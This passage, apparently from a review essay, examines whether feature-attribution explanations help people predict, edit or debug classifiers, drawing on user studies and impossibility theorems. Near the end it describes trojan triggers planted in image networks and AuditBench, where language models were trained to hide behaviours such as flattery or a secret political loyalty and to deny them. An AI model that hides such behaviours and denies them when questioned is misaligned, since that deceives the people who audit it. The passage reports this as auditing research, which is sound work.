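where $x_w$ measures how much the word $w$ appears in the review, $c_w$ is its coefficient and $b$ is a constant. A word has the same coefficient wherever it appears. The student therefore can't learn that "clean" means something different after "not", which BERT can.

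The student matched BERT's label on 88.2% of the new reviews. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often BERT labeled these reviews genuine. Most reviews on TripAdvisor presumably are genuine, and if BERT labeled 85% of the new ones genuine, a student that labeled every review genuine would have matched it 85% of the time. Better evidence that the student imitates BERT is that the student's highlights and word list helped people change BERT's outputs.

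People who saw the list flipped 40.6% of outputs in training and 31.6% at test, 19 points more than the controls. They also kept adding and removing the cue words after the list had gone. Cue words appeared in 17.1% of insertions in training and 18.2% at test, and in 21.2% of deletions in training and 23.7% at test. A comparison with the control group would make these figures more informative, since some cue words may be common ones that anyone would add or remove.

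There are a few plausible reasons why the list carried over better than highlights. Participants saw the same 40 words throughout training, whereas the highlighted words changed with each review. The list also spared them some of the learning, because it already contained words that mattered across thousands of reviews. Perhaps most usefully, it gave them words to add. A highlight can only mark a word already in the review, so it suggests deletions and substitutions but not the new word that would make the review look genuine.

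The same properties may explain how people became better at editing without becoming better at guessing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the student gives "luxury" a coefficient of 0.9 and "bathroom" a coefficient of −0.6. Someone who remembers only that the first word suggests "fake" and the second "genuine" can cut "luxury", mention the bathroom, and lower the student's score by 1.5. To guess the label, she would also need to know whether the rest of the review adds up to more or less than zero. Arora and colleagues had already argued that people might pick up a few associations between words and outputs without understanding how those associations combine.

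The word list is a global explanation, so its success isn't evidence that local feature attributions help. The student's highlights are harder to classify because they appear on one review at a time but are based on coefficients that are the same for every review. Without the list, these highlights raised the test flip rate to 21.3%, but the gain over controls was not quite significant.

The design can't fully separate the effect of the list from the effect of its source, because no group saw the list by itself and no group saw a list of the words that integrated gradients had scored highest across many reviews. But adding the list to the student's highlights did help. At test, people with both cut BERT's confidence by 23.6 points, compared with 14.9 for people with the highlights alone. The published intervals imply that the difference is between roughly 3 and 14 points.

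### How much of the help disappeared?

It would be easy to conclude from the integrated-gradients result that people had help in the moment and learned nothing. The intervals don't support so firm a conclusion. This table gives the gain in outputs flipped, in percentage points, over the controls for the same model:

| Model and explanation | Gain in training (95% interval) | Gain at test (95% interval) |
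|---|---|---|
| BERT, LIME | −0.5 (−8.6 to 7.6) | −4.4 (−12.5 to 3.7) |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 8.8 (0.6 to 16.9) | 1.2 (−6.7 to 9.1) |
| BERT, imitation highlights | 17.1 (8.8 to 25.4) | 7.3 (−0.8 to 15.4) |
| BERT, imitation highlights and word list | 25.6 (17.5 to 33.7) | 18.7 (10.8 to 26.6) |
| Logistic regression, its own coefficients | 29.3 (16.5 to 42.1) | 2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) |

The test interval for integrated gradients runs from −6.7 to 9.1 points. It includes both zero and the full training gain of 8.8, so the data are compatible with people keeping all of the gain or none of it. A significant gain in training followed by a non-significant one at test does not establish that the gain shrank. The drop is 7.6 points, and if the two estimates were independent, its interval would run from about −4 to 19. The true interval is probably narrower because the same people produced both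 estimates, but how much narrower can't be calculated from the published figures.

A larger version of this experiment could settle the question. Judging from the width of the intervals, it would need roughly 165 people per group, instead of 25, to have an 80% chance of detecting a lasting gain half as large as the gain in training.

The logistic regression gives much clearer evidence that the benefit of highlights can disappear when they are removed. People who saw its coefficients as highlights flipped 36.7% of its outputs in training, compared with 8.2% for the controls. At test the rates were 16.0% and 15.0%. The intervals for the two gains are far from overlapping. Unfaithful highlights can't explain the drop, because a logistic regression uses exactly these coefficients to compute its output. Changing weights can't explain it either, because each word had the same weight in every review.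 The participants saw accurate, consistent weights on 20 reviews, with live feedback, yet did barely better than the controls a few minutes later. It would be interesting to know whether a list of 40 words would have helped this group at test too.

Seeing the coefficients may have had a smaller lasting effect. At test, people who had seen them cut the logistic regression's confidence by 8.9 points on average, compared with 5.9 for the controls. Arora and colleagues write in their text that this difference is significant at the 5% level, but their table marks it as significant only at the 10% level and gives an interval of −0.2 to 6.0. That interval implies a p-value of about 0.07, so the table is probably right. Their 2022 abstract nevertheless presents the larger reduction as a main finding. They also state that the imitation's highlights alone helped people lower BERT's confidence at test,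 but the interval for that result, −0.7 to 10.7, also includes zero. Among the test results, only those for the word list are clearly distinguishable from no effect, and they remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The experiment's schedule could have raised or lowered scores on the test. Participants saw one test review after every two training reviews, to avoid the forgetting that Hase and Bansal's students had reported, so they didn't have to remember what they had learned for long. But the first test review came after only two highlighted examples, and test reviews came after an average of 11. Someone who worked out the important words only towards the end of the session would have had few test reviews left on which to show it.

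The short gap between seeing the help and taking the test is a bigger concern for the word list. Participants had seen the list minutes before each test review, and crowdworkers at home could have written down some of the words or taken a screenshot. Anyone who did so still had help during the test. Even if nobody did, the test did not measure performance after a longer delay.

### Other experiments with editing

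A direct replication is hard to find, so the result for the word list depends on one group of about 25 people and one model from 2018. Two other experiments are relevant to parts of this result.

In *Challenge AI's Mind* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2018), 112 crowdworkers tried to write sentences that a sentiment classifier would get wrong. Some started with an empty box and saw no explanations. Others started from a sentence that the classifier had already misclassified and saw LIME highlights after each attempt. Both groups succeeded about 38% of the time. The LIME group took 56 seconds per sentence and the other group took 65, but Fu and colleagues suspect that this was because editing a sentence is quicker than writing one. The experiment can't separate the effect of LIME from that of the starting sentence, and it did not test the LIME group without highlights. Still, it is another case in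 which LIME did not visibly help people fool a text classifier, even while it was on the screen.

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, come closer to testing what people remember. Their 340 participants predicted a neural network's outputs on 40 wines or mushrooms, each described by six attributes, then tried to flip its output on 40 more by changing one attribute at a time. Participants learned about the network from a set of weights, a decision tree, or a mixture, and all of them did part of each task with the explanation hidden. They got no feedback on their edits, so unlike Arora and colleagues' participants, they couldn't find a good change by trial and error.

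Hiding the decision tree lowered people's accuracy at predicting the network's output from 78.7% to 63.9% on the mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on the wines. Hiding the weights did not significantly change accuracy. On the wines, people who had learned the weights flipped 43.6% of the outputs, compared with 26.8% for people who had learned the tree. On the mushrooms, the type of explanation made no significant difference to the edits.

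This is some evidence that people can remember a short, fixed set of weights. But these were global weights, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues had no group without explanations. People saw the network's actual output after each prediction, so those who did well with the weights hidden may have learned from this feedback. Another 300 people did not take part because they failed a comprehension check, so the results describe people who already understood how to read the explanations.

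In a preliminary study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud, and some of the students' comments suggest what stays in memory. One student couldn't recall any weight beyond the first, which he remembered as minus 500. Another relied on remembering that a mushroom's width counted in one direction and its height in the other. Direction matters more than exact weight to someone trying to change an output, and there are far fewer directions to learn for six attributes than for the words in a hotel review.

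## Why might many local explanations fail to add up to knowledge of the model?

Knowing which way a feature counts is most useful if it always counts the same way. In many models it doesn't, and the lessons of separate cases can then cancel out. Suppose a model has two features, each equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the other one is, and its output is their product:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2.$$

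The output is 1 when the features match and −1 when they differ. To find the SHAP scores, start with the expected output when neither feature is known, which is 0. Learning $x_1$ alone leaves it at 0, because $x_2$ could still go either way, and the same holds for learning $x_2$ alone. Only both together settle the output. So

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr] = \tfrac12\,x_1 x_2,$$

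and $\phi_2$ is the same. Each feature always gets half the output.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

A user who wants to know what $x_1 = 1$ does will see a score of +0.5 in half of the cases and −0.5 in the other half. If she averages the scores, she will conclude that it does nothing, although flipping $x_1$ flips every output. Averaging their absolute values would show her that $x_1$ matters, but not how.

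These scores are all correct, and the four cases together are enough to work out the rule. But the outputs alone are also enough, and she has to look at both features at once to find the rule from either. That is easy with two features, but 30 features make 435 pairs, and some models combine more than two features at a time. Our moderator might see "quiet" in blue in a review of a country inn and in red in a review of an airport hotel, and conclude that the classifier treats the word inconsistently.

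She might also make the opposite mistake and generalise from the first few reviews. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people explanations of simple models (a logistic regression and a decision tree) and asked them to judge statements about what the explanations conveyed and what they left open. People understood feature importance better than counterfactuals or a description of the model's architecture, but they also over-interpreted it more. Those who over-interpreted were more confident than those who saw the limits. Some of the errors involved drawing a global conclusion from a local explanation, or the reverse. The explanations were accurate, so unfaithfulness can't account for the mistakes.

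### What one set of scores can't settle

The product is a single hand-picked model, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorems cover any attribution method that is *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

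Even with only one feature, two models can give an input the same attribution score but respond in opposite ways when that input changes. With a baseline of 0 and an input of $x = 1$, completeness fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$. Let model A be $f(x) = x$, and let model B rise linearly from 0 at $x = 0$ to 2 at $x = 0.5$, then fall linearly through 1 at $x = 1$. Both models give $x$ a score of 1, but raising $x$ to 1.1 raises model A's output to 1.1 and lowers model B's to 0.8. If $x$ were an applicant's income and the output her chance of a loan, a small raise would help her under model A and hurt her under model B, despite the same positive score.

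Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs always exist under two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to continue any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition. Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any score, some model in the class has both.

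The main theorem follows from this. Suppose a user must decide between two hypotheses about the model near an input, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income", and has only the scores to go on. Let specificity be her chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity her chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the model on which she does worst. Whatever rule she uses to read the scores,

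$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 + 0.5.

This is a worst-case result, and the networks people train in practice may not behave this badly. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two replies, one of which is a calculation for very simple models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a bell curve. At $x = 1$, for a suitable baseline, the score and the model's slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. For example, with $n = 2$ and a baseline whose values average 0 and whose squares average 0.75, the score is $0.25a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time.

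The other reply is an experiment by Bilodeau and colleagues, who trained networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but no method did on images. The image result is weaker evidence about people, because each feature was a single pixel, and people don't look at a heatmap to find out what would happen if one pixel were brighter.

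The theorems still allow a user to learn some things about the model. If she knows that the model is linear, she can work out its weights from the scores. If she only cares about very small changes, the gradient is all she needs. She can also skip the scores and run the model again with a different income, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

The theorems concern one attribution at one input, so they don't imply that a hundred attributions would be useless. In the one-feature example, a user who saw the scores at many values of $x$ could trace the whole curve and see where model B's output starts to fall. But each score in this example is the output minus a constant, so a list of the outputs at the same values would have taught her just as much.

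Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They start with every function in a known class that gives the right output for the given input, then discard those that would have produced a different explanation. They call the explanation informative only if the remaining set is less complex than the starting set, meaning that its members are less able to fit random noise. An explanation can therefore rule out some functions and still be uninformative.

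By this standard, SHAP scores are informative if the user knows that the model is a shallow decision tree, but not if she knows only that it is a decision tree. Gradients are informative about functions whose slope and curvature stay low, but not about differentiable functions in general. This is a problem for the field because people most want explanations for models that are too complicated for a single explanation to be informative. But the definition, like the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues, deals with one explanation at a time. It doesn't cover how fast uncertainty shrinks as explanations accumulate, which matters more to someone who sees hundreds of them.

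### Where the model looked, but not what it found there

Even for a single case, a user may not learn what the model responded to, as with the fox ears in Colin and colleagues' study. The same problem arises with text. When the moderator sees "luxury" in red, the classifier may have responded to that word, to any word of praise, or to praise in the opening sentence.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, argue formally that people must bring their own intuitions to an explanation. They distinguish three things a person might understand: the correct answers to the task, the model's outputs, and the model's errors. Explanation methods usually compute explanations from the model. Chen and colleagues assume the model already makes the best prediction it can, so nothing computed from it alone can show that the prediction is wrong. To notice an error,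 the person needs outside knowledge, such as where the prostate is on a scan.

Chen and colleagues argue that without assumptions about what people already know, explanations can't improve people's understanding of the right answers or of the model's errors. But they say explanations may still help people understand the model's outputs, even people with no intuitions about the task. Their argument therefore doesn't explain by itself why people so often fail to predict a model.

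It does suggest how the missing content could mislead people. In experiments with simulated models, Chen and colleagues found that people agreed with a prediction more often when the explanation matched their intuitions. They also agreed more often when the researchers disguised the task so that intuitions couldn't help. Chen and colleagues say these experiments support their theory but don't directly prove it. If people treat a sensible-looking highlight as confirmation, they may also assume that the model uses the highlighted feature as they would. A moderator who thinks gushing praise is suspicious will probably read the red "luxury" as evidence that the classifier treats gushing praise the same way. If the classifier has only learned a habit of one group of paid reviewers, she will mispredict what it does.

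### Heatmaps that point to the wrong place

This section has so far assumed that the scores are accurate, but in practice they may not be. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random numbers and checked whether the saliency maps changed. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test, but the maps from some other popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, changed little. A map that looks much the same for a trained network and a randomized one can't teach anyone much about what the network learned in training.

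The sanity checks didn't test users' understanding, so they didn't show how much faithfulness matters to people. Baer and colleagues tested this directly by making heatmaps wrong by known amounts. Their 200 participants looked at wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. Each line was a random walk of 200 points, with a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added over 30 points somewhere along it. The random walk had bumps of similar size, so the added peak or valley was hard to find without a heatmap.

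A computer assigned the classes by the peak-or-valley rule, with no real AI involved, so Baer and colleagues knew the true explanation exactly. They could shift the heatmap sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct stretch. Each person saw heatmaps at one accuracy level, practised on 20 lines with feedback, and then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. The heatmaps stayed in view throughout, and guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

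| Overlap with the true region | People | Correct predictions | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People with 70% overlap did significantly worse than those with 85% or 100%. The difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with an interval from about 15 points worse to 2 points better. Going from 70% to 55% made no detectable difference. Baer and colleagues suggest that understanding may collapse below some threshold and then stay flat. But people with 70% overlap already scored within five points of chance, so their scores had little room to fall. A steady decline that reached chance would produce much the same results.

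With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 80% of the test lines correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above 75%. Wrong heatmaps seem to have lowered the averages mainly by reducing the number of people who learned to predict well, rather than by taking a few points off everyone's score.

People in the fully correct group had a heatmap that always marked the right stretch of the line, a model with a single rule, and feedback on 20 examples, yet only 14 of 51 could name the rule afterwards. The heatmap didn't show whether the marked stretch contained a peak or a valley, so people had to work that out themselves. Of the 23 high scorers, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. The 11 who didn't name the right rule may have learned to use the heatmap without forming a correct idea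 of the model, or they may have found the shapes hard to describe. Across all four groups, 23 people wrote only about the heatmap, not the line underneath, when asked what the model was using.

In the experiment, the random walk partly masked some of the peaks and valleys, so even someone who applied the rule perfectly might have made mistakes. There was no group without heatmaps, so we can't tell whether a bad heatmap is worse than none. Real attribution methods may also go wrong in ways that don't resemble a sideways shift. It is unclear where LIME or SHAP would fall on this scale, because different measures of faithfulness give different answers.

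### Reading the bars and remembering them

Participants in that experiment never had to remember a heatmap. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people reason from local attributions both while they can see them and afterwards. They showed 335 crowdworkers the outputs of classifiers that used five attributes to predict wine quality, income or forest type. One group saw signed attributions from LIME or SHAP, with red and blue bars for the two labels. Another saw "importance" bars, which left out the evidence against the output, and a third saw no explanations. In each of two rounds, people practised on 10 cases with feedback and then predicted the classifier's output on 18 cases with the bars and 18 without.

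These are the percentages of correct predictions:

| Classifier | Attributions in view | Attributions removed | Importance in view | Importance removed | Never shown either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 85.8 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.7 | 68.4 |
| Wine quality | 83.8 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 69.1 | 61.3 |
| Forest type | 94.7 | 56.6 | 61.7 | 58.6 | 58.0 |

On forest type, people were almost perfect with attributions in view, but without them they did no better than people who had never seen any. An earlier study, in which 20 students thought aloud, suggests why. Everyone who saw signed bars came to use the same strategy of weighing the red against the blue and choosing the larger side. This works because the scores add up, at least roughly, to the output, so it is a form of leakage. A person can do it without looking at the attributes, and would then learn nothing about which values produce which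 bars.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues write that people who had trained with either kind of bar significantly outperformed the third group once the bars were removed. The comparisons in their appendix support this only for importance bars on wine quality. The attribution group's 11-point lead on income is large enough to matter if it is real, but it wasn't statistically significant. The training should have favoured learning, because people had to predict the output on every practice case before they saw the bars.

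To find out what people were doing without the bars, Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted a model of memory to each person's answers. It assumes that people judge a new case $x$ by recalling earlier cases $x'$, each with a weight of

$$S(x, x') = e^{-\alpha\, d(x, x') + A}, \qquad A = -\lambda \ln \Delta t,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the cases, $\alpha$ is how strongly that distance counts, and $\Delta t$ is the time since the person saw the earlier case. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so a case seen four times as long ago counts half as much. Once $A$ falls below a threshold, the person can't recall the case at all.

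According to the fitted model, only 32% to 65% of people who had trained with attributions, depending on the dataset, kept trying to add them up from memory. The rest focused on a few attributes that seemed to matter, as did people who had never seen an explanation. This would explain why the groups' scores were often close. I wouldn't rely on the exact shares, because the strategies are inferred from patterns of answers. Two ordinary machine-learning models also fitted the attribution data better than this model did, by the measure that penalises extra parameters.

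A few people learned a pattern in the explanations instead of in the classifier. One student classified a wine as the first type whenever the bar for vinegar taint was longer than the bar for alcohol, and ignored the wine's actual values. Such a rule can't be applied to wines shown without the bars.

Relying on memory doesn't always reduce accuracy this much. In Bin Rawshan and colleagues' comparison of rules and weights, where all the explanations were global, hiding the decision tree hurt accuracy but hiding the weights had no clear effect. In the wine task, people predicted 72.3% of outputs correctly from memory of the weights and 63.9% from memory of the tree. Using a tree from memory requires recalling a sequence of attributes, thresholds and branches, and an error at any step can lead to the wrong answer. Many people given weights remembered only roughly how each attribute affected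 the output, and in simulations this strategy was the least sensitive to poor memory.

Local attributions are harder to remember than global weights. A set of six global weights stays the same over 40 cases, but a local attribution for five attributes gives the user five new scores for each case, or 50 over ten cases. She needs to remember how each score depends on the attribute's value, and perhaps on the other attributes as well.

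But even when a word's score is the same in every explanation, people may not learn it. When Arora and colleagues removed the highlights that showed their logistic regression's fixed word weights, most of the benefit disappeared. Most likely, people read the colours off the screen and either didn't try to learn the weights or couldn't remember them.

### What could a better method fix?

Poor faithfulness is the simplest of these problems to fix, at least in principle. Baer and colleagues found that hardly anyone learned the rule from badly misplaced heatmaps, which suggests that the problem is worth fixing. But their results also suggest that many people would still not learn the rule from perfect heatmaps.

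A method could also supply some of the missing content by naming the property a classifier responded to, such as snow or the length of a fox's ears, where a heatmap only marks the location. This would still be a local explanation, because it would explain a single output. But it would work only if the property had a name that the user knew, and a network may well rely on textures that have no name.

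What people remember depends more on interface design than on how a method computes its scores. An interface can show fewer features, or keep showing the same ones, as the global word list did for people editing hotel reviews. It can also hide the part of the explanation that gives the answer away, so people have to think about the attribute values. The importance bars did this to some extent. They produced the only significant unaided gain in the *CoAX* experiment, on one classifier, but showed no clear benefit on the other two.

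Whatever the method, an explanation of how a model treats one review doesn't show how it treats a very different one, unless the user already knows that the model is simple. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how simple or stable the model is, or give explanations that hold for a whole region around the input. For the product model, such an explanation might be "raising $x_1$ raises the output as long as $x_2 = 1$". Adding its counterpart for $x_2 = -1$ would give the user the rule. But stating conditions doesn't fully solve the problem. Anchors already state them, and Günther and colleagues prove that anchors too are uninformative about decision trees in general.

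The more a model's features interact, the more local explanations a user needs. In a product of 20 features that are each 1 or -1, the effect of the first depends on the values of the other 19, which have more than half a million combinations. A user could not realistically go through them one at a time, and would learn much more from a single global statement that the product is negative when the number of minus ones is odd. The husky classifier, which people did learn about from heatmaps, was at the other extreme because one statement about the background covered most of what it did.

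## Do attributions let people find a model's hidden flaws?

A classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow behind them has learned a *shortcut*, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in general. It will do well on test pictures that resemble its training pictures and badly on others. Finding a shortcut is a demanding test of whether someone understands a model, because the flaw is a rule the model applies across cases. Chen, Johnson and colleagues therefore treat detecting bugs in training data as a global problem and predicting a single output as a local one (*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, 2022).

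### Snow behind the wolves

In the LIME paper's husky example, Ribeiro and colleagues built the flaw in on purpose by picking 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told huskies from wolves. Then they saw the same ten pictures with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three judges read the answers and decided by majority whether each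 student had mentioned the snow or the background.

After the students saw the explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 of 27 to 3, and the number who said it might be using the snow rose from 12 to 25.

The change is too large to put down to chance, but the study had no comparison group that went through the second round without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, especially since being asked the same questions again suggests that there was something to notice. The two mistakes were also good clues, and 12 students had already considered the snow among other theories. Colin and colleagues' later prediction test, which included a group without heatmaps, makes it likely that the explanations caused much of the change.

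The experiment doesn't show whether people would find a less obvious flaw. Snow is easy to see and name, and it was in about half of the pictures. The students also knew from their courses that classifiers can rely on irrelevant features.

### Would you sell this classifier?

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the predicted breeds and a saliency map for each picture. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One classifier was normal and another relied on the pictures' backgrounds. The rest had other defects, such as wrong labels in the training data or a top layer whose weights had been reset to random numbers.

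Testers gave the normal classifier a median rating of 4 with plain gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For the classifier that relied on the background, the medians were 2, 2 and 3. Most testers noticed that the background classifier's maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Testers rejected the other defective classifiers more firmly, but mostly because those classifiers predicted the wrong breeds.

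Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models using attributions. That seems a little too negative, since a fall from 4 to 2 is large on a five-point scale. But every participant saw attribution maps, so we can't tell how much of the fall the maps caused. The researchers also acknowledge that people who know what a beagle looks like need a map less than people judging a model in an unfamiliar field.

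### Does it help to know what to look for?

A second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), tested whether people could find a shortcut without knowing what it might be. The researchers trained models to rely on a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog-breed classifiers on the same kind of scale. Only one of the two groups knew about the possible shortcuts.

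Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how sensitive an output is to a concept that the user names, or training images that had influenced the output. A control group saw only predictions. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Flawed model, not told | Normal model, told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
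| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that only people who had TCAV and knew about the shortcuts rejected the flawed model. But those people were also more suspicious of the normal model, so, as with discernment earlier, we can compare each group's ratings of the two models. SmoothGrad users and TCAV users both gave the flawed model a median rating one point lower than the normal one, whether or not they knew about the shortcuts. People without explanations did not rate it lower. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the maps gave people some reason to doubt the model, though not enough to reject it.

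The researchers conclude more broadly that explanations can help a user identify a visible shortcut if the user already suspects it. For attributions, they base this mainly on measurements that didn't involve people. In one test, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children in one age group and trained a model to predict age group. They then used a similarity score, where 1 means identical, to compare the model's saliency maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag.

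On X-rays with the tag, the similarity was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the attribution method. When the shortcut was a blurred background, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21. Even for a normal model that ignored the tag, the maps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal, so a user who saw the tag highlighted could not safely conclude that the model was using it.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the flawed model's maps with the normal model's on X-rays without the tag. The similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, which is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the shortcut had some effect on the maps even when the tag was absent. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from flawed and clean models, and argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. But someone auditing a single model has no clean version to compare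 it with, and can't tell from a slightly unusual map of a hand that the cause is a hospital tag.

### Why the suspicion has to come first

An attribution can reveal a hospital tag only if the X-ray has one, and only if the user asks about the output that the tag promotes. If a share $s$ of the images contains the tag, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ randomly chosen maps is

$$1 - (1-s)^n.$$

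If one X-ray in 100 has the tag, a user who looks at 20 maps has an 18% chance of seeing it, and needs about 300 maps for a 95% chance. The user must then notice the tag among everything else the maps mark. A user who already suspects the tag can look at 20 tagged X-rays instead.

Some errors happen because a shortcut the model relies on is missing from the input. In an experiment from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier learned to recognise sheep by a red patch in the training pictures, then mistook a sheep without a patch for a cow. A Grad-CAM map of that picture can't show the cause, because there is no patch to highlight. The researchers found the cause by tracing the prediction to the training pictures that had most influenced it.

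Once someone suspects a shortcut, however, there is a more direct way to confirm it than looking at a map. She can add the tag to images that lack it and count how often the output changes. Adebayo and colleagues did this to make sure that their flawed models really were flawed. If the tag goes with class $j$, their score is

$$P\bigl(f(x_{\text{tag}}) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\bigr),$$

where $x_{\text{tag}}$ is the image $x$ with the tag added. They called a model flawed if the score was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1 for every shortcut and class. This test avoids the false alarms, so attributions are most reliable at a job that users can often do better without them. What they could add is the suspicion itself.

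### Planting flaws to test the tools

Researchers have since built benchmarks from planted flaws, so that they can check whether a tool finds them. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 "trojans" in an image network, each of which makes a particular trigger produce a wrong label. For example, a green star on a picture of a wallet made the network label it "orangutan" 98% of the time.

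They ran 16 attribution methods on pictures that already contained a trigger and measured how well each map matched the trigger's location. Most of the methods struggled to do better than a simple edge detector. That is a poor result under easy conditions, but the test didn't measure what people can learn from the maps. A map that marked only the tips of a star-shaped trigger would match its outline badly and still show a person what the trigger was. But a person who sees a wallet with a green star and the label "orangutan" could probably find the trigger without a map.

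Finding a trigger is harder without any pictures that contain it, and attributions can't be used in that case. Casper and colleagues tested nine tools that generate images to push the network towards a chosen label. They showed the results to 1,000 people, who picked the trigger from eight options. People were right no more than 50% of the time with any single tool, compared with 12.5% for guessing. With all nine tools together they were right 49% of the time, according to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which built on the benchmark.

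Recent benchmarks use language models, with AI agents as the investigators. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which collected the model's continuations of many varied texts, raised this to 58.0%, while tools that used the model's internals did less well.

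None of those tools was a local feature attribution, so the benchmark didn't measure how well attributions would do. But some of the tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use, because it consulted the tool too little, couldn't separate the evidence from the noise, or didn't turn it into a hypothesis. Attributions probably have a similar problem. The testers in the dog-breed study saw maps that marked the wrong part of the picture and recommended the classifier anyway.

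Planted flaws may not be a good guide to natural ones. Casper and colleagues point out that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, which could make trojans easier to find than ordinary bugs. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results for language models can depend heavily on how researchers trained the behaviour in. Some planted flaws may also be barely present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, and only seven showed their documented behaviour clearly enough to pass. The paper compared these models with Qwen3-14B, so they were probably AuditBench's smaller versions, not the Llama models behind the percentages above. Still, if a model doesn't show its supposed flaw, an investigator's failure to find it is weak evidence that the tools don't work.

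### Reading thousands of maps at once

Defenders of attributions can reply that an auditor doesn't have to read maps one by one. A program can compute them for a whole dataset and look for patterns, which deals with the problem of rare shortcuts. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) traces this approach to 2019 work by Lapuschkin and colleagues, who sorted attribution maps into clusters and had people inspect the clusters.

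*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) presents a newer version, which divides each image into meaningful regions, averages the saliency within each region, and collects the averages in a table. If one kind of region scores highly for a class that it should be irrelevant to, an auditor can investigate. In tests, the tables revealed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of images, and some that barely affected the model's accuracy, which an ordinary test might have missed.

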